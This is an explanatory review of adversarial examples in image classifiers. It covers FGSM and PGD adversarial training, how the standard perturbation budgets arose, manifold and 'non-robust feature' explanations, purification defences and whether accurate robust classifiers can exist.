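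Linearity could also explain transfer, if different models trained on the same task learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a deep network and a shallow linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 84.6% of the attacked digits that both got wrong. A very different model, which responds to how close an input is to a stored pattern, agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that linearity did not explain all the shared mistakes.

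*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". Modern networks are made of many linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces between an image and its perturbed version. The two images lay on different pieces, and there were more pieces in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation of the linear explanation. The result does refute the claim that a network is exactly linear near an image, but the attack works without exact linearity as long as the slope at the image remains a fair guide to the loss across the whole step. This is often true for small budgets and less so for large ones.

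### The fast gradient sign method

For a nonlinear network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the loss in place of the weights:

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one gradient computation per image. The attacker has to choose ε first, and the attack then either succeeds or fails on each image, so the natural summary is the error rate at that ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits, and a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

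The speed of the attack also made it practical to train on fresh perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network to minimize the average of its loss on each clean image and its loss on the FGSM version of that image, which they recomputed as the weights changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, which is consistent with the coin-toss calculation.

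Much of their interest in this training was in its effect on ordinary accuracy. It reduced the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%.

For a linear model with labels y of +1 or −1, they could write the loss under attack exactly:

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b))\big).$$

The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss for each example, whereas in the objective that Xu and colleagues studied it was a separate term outside the loss. A penalty inside the loss fades once the model classifies an example by a wide margin, but a separate penalty on the weights does not. When Goodfellow and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the first layer of their MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error, while adversarial training worked well with an ε a hundred times larger.

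### Copying labels to unlabelled points

Goodfellow and colleagues also described adversarial training as a way for a model to request labels for new inputs, with the labels supplied by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" instead of a person. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow made this idea the main justification for the norm ball.

Real attackers can send a classifier any input, so ideally a test would cover every possible input. But scoring a classifier requires a correct label for each test input, and paying people to label every image an attack produces is slow and expensive. If every image within distance ε of a labelled cat is also a cat, a program can reuse the original label and score the attack automatically.

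Goodfellow said that the budget, ε, should be as large as possible without changing the true class of the input, so that the test covers as many inputs as it can. He called it a common misconception that the perturbations have to be imperceptible. They are small only because nobody has a reliable way to label images further from the original.

It also gives a way to choose between norms. A good norm for copying labels puts images of different classes far apart and harmless variations of the same image close together. Goodfellow's search for the closest MNIST digits of different classes covered all four norms. He compared these pairs with a 4 to which he had added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel.

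| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in L0: a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L1: a 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest in L2: a 4 and a 9 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L∞: a 4 and a 9 | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is still plainly a 4, but its L2 distance from the original is 4.8, which is more than the 2.83 between one particular 4 and a 9. An L2 ball large enough to include the noise could therefore also include a real change of class. The L∞ distance is smaller for the noise (0.3) than for a change of class (at least 0.76). An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can't erase or add a stroke, because that requires changing a few pixels almost completely.

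Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, had made the same point to students with three perturbations of L2 length 3.96. One changed the digit's true class, one added harmless noise, and one produced an image that was not a digit. He said that 3.96 was small and that he and his colleagues typically used 7, which is the L2 length of changing all 784 pixels by 0.25.

This is a good argument against using L2 on MNIST, but a weaker argument for using L∞ in general. Goodfellow granted that L0 and L1 do better in other examples and that his noise happened to suit L∞. A single white dot in the corner of a digit image is also harmless, yet its L∞ distance can be the largest possible. He also limited the argument to recognising objects in images. He said that for malware, the relevant changes are those that preserve what the program does.

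### Carlini and Wagner's three norms

Carlini and Wagner were less committed to L∞. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, choosing these three because earlier papers had used them. They wrote that no distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. They passed "no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal" and left finding a better one to future research.

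Carlini and Wagner also had a practical reason for using these norms. They were attacking defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and had argued that it was secure in L0 and L∞. To refute those claims, Carlini and Wagner had to attack in the same norms, and their attacks succeeded on every image. Defences had thus adopted the norms of the early attacks, and the attacks on those defences then used the same norms.

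Carlini and Wagner still looked for the smallest perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues had, and criticised FGSM as a method built for speed. Researchers who used fixed budgets later had to adapt Carlini and Wagner's attacks. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019), for example, describes running one of these attacks and rejecting every result outside the ball.

### Mądry and colleagues: survive everything in the set

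In 2017, Mądry and colleagues turned the budget into a specification. For each image, they defined a set S of permitted perturbations, which replaces the ball in the nested formula given earlier. If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no permitted attack can succeed, including ones not yet invented. Earlier defenders had mostly shown that particular attacks failed.

The framework works with any set S of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture which images look alike to people, and chose the L∞ ball because Goodfellow and colleagues had recently studied it. Mądry's group called better notions of similarity an important direction for future research. In a talk on the work, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry urged researchers to be precise about what they want to be secure against "and what is ok to be vulnerable to".

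Robust optimisation was old by then, and Mądry credited two 2015 papers, by Ruitong Huang and colleagues and by Uri Shaham and colleagues, with similar formulations for neural networks. Those groups approximated the inner maximum with a single step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

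Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the permitted set. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2, so the attacker may move a pixel value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack starts from a random point in the ball, where this value might be 105. If the gradient is positive, the value rises to 107. A second positive gradient raises it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value falls to 106. All 3,072 values move this way at once, for seven rounds during training and 20 in the hardest test.

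PGD might stop at a poor solution, because the loss inside the ball has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find a much higher loss than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. If the conjecture holds, accuracy under PGD is close to true robust accuracy.

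In each round of training, they ran PGD on a batch of images against the current weights and then updated the weights on the perturbed images alone. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that such updates go in the right direction if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss under attack fell steadily all the same. They reported these accuracies for the trained networks:

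| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

The same CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% accuracy under PGD. The defence therefore greatly improved accuracy under PGD but lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

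Accuracy against a weak attack can be misleading. When Mądry and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images and 90.3% of clean ones, but no PGD images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had also reported higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. Its network, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, scored 76.6% on clean images and over 86% on attacked ones. The paper called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is predictable enough that a network can learn to recognise it and recover the label. The 17.9% error rate of 2014 was also measured against FGSM alone. In a revised version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues described models trained on FGSM images as "completely vulnerable" to slightly better attacks.

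The MNIST result also depends partly on the data. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can lower a full-ink pixel only from 1 to 0.7 and raise a blank one only from 0 to 0.3, so a network that rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most of the attack. The first layer of the trained network had learned to apply such thresholds. The network's accuracy fell sharply just above ε = 0.3, possibly because the thresholds were fitted to that value. The CIFAR-10 network had no such shortcut, and its accuracy declined more smoothly.

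### How 0.3 and 8/255 became standard

Mądry and colleagues gave no reason for either budget. The MNIST budget is close to the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had defended in their footnote. For CIFAR-10, they had used 0.1 without defending it, and because their pixel values were rescaled, that figure does not convert neatly to brightness steps. Kurakin and colleagues had tested 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps on ImageNet.

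Mądry and colleagues argued for an upper limit on ε. Shaham's group had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, but an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can achieve that score. The argument rules out budgets above 0.5 but does not single out 0.3. It also does not help set a limit for photographs, which change class long before they turn grey.

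Other researchers adopted the budgets along with the method. Mądry and colleagues published their code and trained networks, and challenged others to break the networks at the same budgets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes testing against iterative attacks as standard practice by early 2018, and a year later *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* listed 0.3 and 8/255 as the typical budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Usage was never completely uniform, though, and *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives 0.1 and 4/255 as the common choices.

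Some researchers later checked by eye what the CIFAR-10 budget allows. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that changes become visible at about 16/255 and that people can no longer recognise the class at about 30/255. According to *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), attacked images look like the originals at 8/255, some look partly modified at 16/255, and the true label often changes at 32/255. These informal judgements broadly agree, and they suggest that perturbations of up to 8/255 leave the true label of most images unchanged.

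The justifications for the ball would lead to different budgets. Sensor precision allows at most one brightness step, and imperceptibility allows perhaps 8 to 16. Copying labels as widely as possible would call for a budget near the point where classes begin to change, which seems to be between 16 and 30. None of these justifications is a reason to choose 8 in particular. Its main advantage is that it lets researchers compare a new defence with all the earlier ones, which is useful but reveals little about security. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work did. For a set of greyscale medical images, it lowers the budget to 3/255 to keep the perturbations imperceptible and the labels correct.

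### Goodfellow's verdict in 2018

By 2018 researchers had extended PGD training to ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes a training run on 53 machines and a defence that also trains the network to give similar scores to an image and its perturbed version. Goodfellow treated this defence as the state of the art in his lecture that year but was unhappy with where the field had gone.

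He called the norm ball a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly in biology, a convenient subject for basic research. The game was clearly defined and hard for the defender to win. He did not consider it a model of any practical security problem, and one of his slides said that real attacks will not be in the norm ball.

Even for an attacker who did play by these rules, a high robust accuracy would not settle which model to use. Goodfellow compared the ImageNet defence with an undefended network, supposing that a fraction p of inputs are under attack and that all errors cost the same. A model's overall accuracy is then

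$$(1-p)\times\text{clean accuracy}+p\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

The defended network did better only if p was above about 7.1%. The true threshold could differ, because a better attack might lower either network's robust accuracy.

He was more disappointed that the game had not served its purpose. He had hoped that some simple idea, perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would do well both inside the ball, where researchers can measure performance, and on the many inputs outside it that they can't label. Results inside the ball would then have indicated how well a defence worked across a much larger space. Instead, the best results came from optimising the score directly, and the resulting defences did not generalise beyond the ball. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, for instance, failed against L1 attacks.

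For Mądry, this outcome is less of a failure. A defender who specifies an L∞ ball has asked for protection inside it and accepted the risk outside it, and a defender who expects a different attacker can put a different set into the same formula. This reasoning holds if the defender can specify what the attacker may do. Goodfellow wanted a classifier that would also resist attacks no one had specified, and robust accuracy had turned out to be a poor predictor of that resistance.

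He recommended looking for methods that improve robust accuracy without training on it directly, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from being completely certain of any answer. He thought these methods were the most likely to work outside the ball, because their designers had not fitted them to one kind of attack. He also asked for new attack models and work on messy real problems, and said that a practical way to measure performance in realistic scenarios would be among the best contributions to the field.

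## Where perturbed inputs lie relative to natural data

A list of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1 is a valid CIFAR-10 image, but it looks like static. Natural images are far more regular; for example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Many researchers therefore suppose that natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, like a sheet of paper in a room. This is called the manifold hypothesis, and the thin region is called the data manifold.

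*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a surface of dimension k in a space of d dimensions. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. Nobody knows k for photographs, but a rough estimate comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) notes that the list can be 10 to 100 times shorter than the image and still produce a very similar picture. For CIFAR-10, that would put k between about 30 and 300.

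A norm ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions of the input space. If the data manifold has dimension k = 30, only about 1% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along it, so nearly all of the ball is off the manifold. Because training and test images both come from the manifold, ordinary training does little to control a classifier's outputs elsewhere in the ball, and clean accuracy doesn't measure them.

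If adversarial examples are errors in this neglected region, a defender might remove them without affecting real images, perhaps by moving each input back to the manifold before classifying it. If they depend on something in the images themselves, removing them may reduce accuracy.

### How a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in densely scattered "pockets". Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such pockets, and proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a flat boundary.

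Suppose inputs have two features and all the data lie on the horizontal axis, with class A at (1, 0) and class B at (−1, 0). Any straight boundary through the origin, except the horizontal axis itself, separates the classes perfectly. If the boundary is tilted away from the vertical by an angle θ, its distance from each point is cos θ.

| Tilt | Accuracy on the data | Distance to the boundary | Movement along the data | Movement off the data |
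|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 100% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 80° | 100% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 89° | 100% | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0.017 |

When the angle is 80°, an attacker can change the label of (1, 0) by moving it to just beyond (0.97, −0.17). Almost all of this movement is away from the line. If the defender moves the point straight back to the line, it lands near (0.97, 0) and gets the correct label again.

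Real data vary at least slightly in every direction. Tanay and Griffin analysed normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Increasing the boundary's tilt from 9° to 81° brings it about six times closer to a point on the main axis but changes only 0.2% of the predictions, so it would hardly affect accuracy on clean data.

In their experiments with linear SVMs, a weak penalty on the weights let the boundary tilt to fit noise in the training data, while a strong penalty pulled it towards the boundary halfway between the class averages. This suggests that better regularisation is a defence, at least for linear models, but a strong penalty can also raise test error, as it did in the MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues. For deep networks, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training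 removes the tilt.

Tanay and Griffin also tested whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear SVM on each version. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, and the perturbations looked equally strong. The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't explain adversarial examples.

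### Many directions off the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that codimension is the key factor. Their attacker can move any point on the manifold by up to ε, so a robust classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. Adversarial training covers only the balls around the training points.

These balls can fill only a small fraction of the tube. Suppose the manifold is a flat plane and the training points form a grid just dense enough for their balls to cover the whole plane. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound is then π/d, so the balls fill at most 3% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. In high dimensions, most of the tube's volume is near its outer edge, almost ε from the plane. A point there is inside a training point's ball only if it is almost directly above or below that training point.

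In one experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked classifiers trained on 450 points from two classes, which lay on parallel planes a distance of 2 apart. After adversarial training with an L2 budget of 1, attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and smaller perturbations sufficed as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same attacked points. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points improved the results of adversarial training, but they still did not match those of the nearest-neighbour classifier. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) uses the same framework to propose a change to adversarial training.

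Nearest-neighbour classifiers did well here because the training points covered the planes densely, which is unlikely for any collection of photographs. On MNIST, an attack designed for these classifiers succeeded, although some of the altered digits had started to look like the target class.

The best evidence for the codimension argument comes from another synthetic dataset, two circles of radius 1 and 3. As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell added dimensions in which the data didn't vary, the robustness of ordinarily trained networks steadily fell. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits also had a higher codimension, but this did not have the same effect. A likely reason is that they used an SVM, whose penalty removes any weight in directions where the data don't vary. A network starts with random weights in those directions, and ordinary training does not remove them.

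Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that with a codimension of 500, 93% of perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. This is weak evidence that attacks favor directions off the manifold, because nearly every random direction in 501 dimensions is that close to perpendicular too.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues suggest that training could first move the decision boundary towards the data manifold until the two almost coincide. Training would then push shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below images of one class and just above images of the other. Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, but this steepness also means that a tiny step in that direction changes the label. An adversarial image of a cat would then lie just off the manifold, in a huge region that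 the network labels "guacamole" although nothing there looks like guacamole.

They could watch both phases directly in two and three dimensions. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. That fits the account, although the distance was already small before training began.

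They also used an autoencoder to split PGD perturbations into a part along the approximate manifold and a part off it. The off-manifold part alone was almost enough to change the label, while the on-manifold part barely affected the scores. When the attack turned an 8 into a 2, the small on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the loops of the 8, as a person would. The much larger off-manifold part looked like noise.

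If this account is right, adversarial training works by deepening the dimples. The boundary then has to bend more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, which could explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Shamir and colleagues leave the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as the main open problem. This problem is serious because the data do not determine how a network should label points off the manifold, so two networks could easily label them differently.

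### Attacks on a manifold that researchers built

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided the problem of an unknown manifold by building a dataset, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates. They also used images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, whose manifolds they had to approximate with generative models, networks that turn a short code into an image.

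They attacked each classifier in two ways. The regular attack was PGD on the pixels, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The on-manifold attack changed the settings of the program, or the latent code of the generative model, so that the result was still a letter or a piece of clothing. They kept the class fixed to preserve the true label.

On FONTS, the nearest point on the manifold to a regular adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. A random perturbation would do much the same, because the images have 784 pixels and the program that generates them has only a few settings.

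In a more informative experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of regular attacks hardly changed. The researchers concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker has searched for. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had also reported errors on the manifold, in experiments on synthetic spheres.

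The two kinds of error need different defences. More ordinary training data reduces on-manifold errors but does little against regular attacks. Adversarial training on the manifold lowered test error, most clearly when training images were scarce, but the benefit was smaller on clothing images, where the generative model was less accurate. Regular adversarial training did protect against regular attacks, but on FONTS it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

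### Perturbations that carry information

So far, the off-manifold directions have been useless for classification. Suppose instead that the second feature in the two-feature example helps tell the classes apart. The first feature averages 1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.05 and −0.05, but its standard deviation is 0.025, so it is faint but reliable. With independent normal noise, the results are as follows.

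| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, using only the first feature | 84% | 82% |
| Most accurate, tilted by 89° | 99% | 9% |

Here the tilt raises clean accuracy by 15 points, so it is not a mistake, and any defence that removes it loses that gain. Tanay and Griffin had allowed for this possibility, but they attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting.

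Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets are full of features like the second one. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0\quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

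In the example, the first quantity is 0.05 for the second feature, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower it to −0.05.

In their main experiment, they trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They perturbed each training image until this network gave it a chosen wrong label, and stored the image with that label. In one version, every cat could become a slightly altered cat labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

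Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call a clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The network trained on this set classified 43.7% of clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 63.3% when the wrong labels were picked at random instead. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 64.4% with the original method of labelling and 87.9% with random labels. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained patterns that also help to classify natural images.

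This could also explain transfer, if separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust classifier, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

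### Objections to the relabelling experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that some of the accuracy came from robust features. When the wrong labels are random, the visible shapes are uncorrelated with the labels, so even a faint trace of the target class in the perturbation can help a network predict them. Goh trained a linear model that could use only provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8% after training on the set in which each class always got the same wrong label. The 63.3% figure therefore probably overstates the role of non-robust features, but this objection does not undermine the 43.7% figure.

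*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it misclassified. A new network trained only on these images, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on clean test images. Wallace attributed this to distillation, in which the first network's mistakes carry information about how it classifies images in general. In another test, a network trained on pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled could classify MNIST digits with 91% accuracy.

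Ilyas and colleagues replied that this supports their view. If the first network tends to label green images as frogs, a second network trained on its mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which is a useful feature. Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric version of Wallace's explanation. The attack moves every image across the first network's decision boundary, and a new network trained to separate the moved images by their new labels ends up with a boundary in almost the same place.

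An experiment by Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, is hard to explain by distillation alone. He designed an attack that makes one network give the wrong answer while ten others, trained on the same task, still give the right one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. The results for an L∞ budget of 8/255 were:

| | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
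|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The original network gave both sets of images their wrong labels. If those labels were enough to reveal how it classifies, the new network should have learned something from both sets, but it learned only from the PGD images. The result also seems to fit poorly with the geometric explanation, since Nakkiran's attack moved images across the original network's boundary too.

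The same experiment shows that adversarial examples without useful features are easy to find. In a further example, Nakkiran used images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white. A simple linear classifier can tell them apart under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. But after he mislabeled 10% of the training images and trained a network until it fitted nearly all of them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image.

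Ilyas and colleagues said they had not meant that all adversarial examples are features, which is how many readers had taken the title of their 2019 paper. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that parts of their explanation could have been clearer. They still claimed that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as some adversarial examples use real features. That claim holds up well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both bugs and features as categories, and treats "adversarial bugs" as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

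It is less clear how general non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines them across several training methods and disputes that they should be called features. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, attacked networks they had fitted to predict activity in the human visual system. Perturbations made for one standard network often failed to affect another of a different design, while those made for adversarially trained networks transferred. These were single-step attacks on an unusual task, but they suggest that standard networks share fewer non-robust features than the transfer results on CIFAR-10 imply.

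### What researchers can show without measuring the manifold

Shamir and colleagues propose that the off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features. This can't be exactly right, because natural images never vary in a direction that is strictly off the manifold, and a feature must vary between natural images, even if only slightly, to improve accuracy on clean test images. The second feature in the example above varies slightly, and whether such a feature is on the manifold depends on how thick one takes the manifold to be.

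In practice, whether a perturbed input counts as off-manifold depends on how the manifold is approximated. An autoencoder compresses data by discarding fine detail, so it is likely to discard faint but predictive patterns as well. A perturbation that uses those patterns would then count as off-manifold. Yet networks can learn a good deal from such patterns. ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail look plain grey to a person, but networks trained on them can still classify about half of the test images correctly.

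Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold of handwritten characters by the flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours, and Shamir and colleagues say that their autoencoder's manifold may have too many or too few dimensions. Experiments like these can show that a perturbation moves an image off a particular approximation of the manifold or, on FONTS, off the true manifold. An image with a grey background pixel is also clearly outside a set of scanned characters whose background pixels are always black. No comparable test exists for photographs, where camera noise alone changes every pixel, so nobody can show that a slightly perturbed photograph could not have occurred naturally.

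Researchers can still test what the accounts predict without locating the manifold, by checking whether a perturbation transfers, whether a new network can learn from it, and whether more ordinary data makes attacks harder. So far, they have found that both kinds of adversarial example exist and that standard attacks produce many that carry useful information.

### Moving inputs back to the manifold

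Purification defences try to undo the attack before classification. They replace each input with a similar image that is natural according to a generative model, as in the two-feature example, where moving the point back to the line restored its label. For this to work, the misclassified inputs must lie off the manifold, the generative model must be accurate, and the attacker must be unable to exploit the purification step itself.

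Early purification defenses used several kinds of generative model. In 2018 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported attacks on two of these defenses. Accuracy fell to 9% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 and to 55% for Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest one its generator can produce. The attack on Defense-GAN also found digits that the generator could produce and the classifier got wrong. Perfect purification would have left these digits unchanged, so the 55% accuracy was due to imperfections in the purification step. Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold examples point to the same weakness.

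Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, revived the approach. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add random noise to the input to mask the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove both. They reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and measured about 47%. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, argue that attacks can make the diffusion model itself turn the input into an image of the wrong class. If so, the defence does not reliably return inputs to the right part of the manifold.

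Purification has worked better with a mathematical guarantee. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) add noise to many copies of an input, clean each copy with a diffusion model and take the classifier's most common answer. A small perturbation can change the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the result if the majority is large enough. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5. The certificate depends on the added noise and the size of the majority, and it holds whether or not the cleaned images lie on the manifold.

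## Whether a classifier can be both accurate and stable

The norm-ball threat model assumes that a classifier can label natural images correctly and give the same answer throughout the ball around each one. Theorists have proved that such a classifier exists for some kinds of data. For other kinds, they have proved that none can exist, or that any classifier that makes a few errors must have an error near almost every input.

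### Room between the classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proved that a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at a budget of ε exists whenever the data are ε-separable, meaning that inputs of different classes are always at least 2ε apart. Balls of radius ε around inputs of different classes then do not overlap, so the classifier never has to give one point two labels.

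Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class, where a class includes every input that could occur with that label, not just the training examples. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than ε, the picture is still less than ε from the cat class. Every other class was at least 2ε away and is still more than ε away, so the label stays the same.

To see whether real images are separable, Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each image to the closest training image of a different class. Their datasets included SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

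| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance between images of different classes exceeds 2ε, once a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images are removed (three of 73,257 images in SVHN). This would hold for MNIST even at the more common budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the budget could rise to 27 brightness steps before the balls around any two images of different classes touched, although people might no longer recognize the original class after a change that large.

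These distances are limited evidence, because a single very different pixel is enough to make the L∞ distance large, and photographs of two different cats are also that far apart. The measurements show that a stable boundary could separate the classes in these collections, but not that a network trained on some of the images could learn where to put the boundary for the rest.

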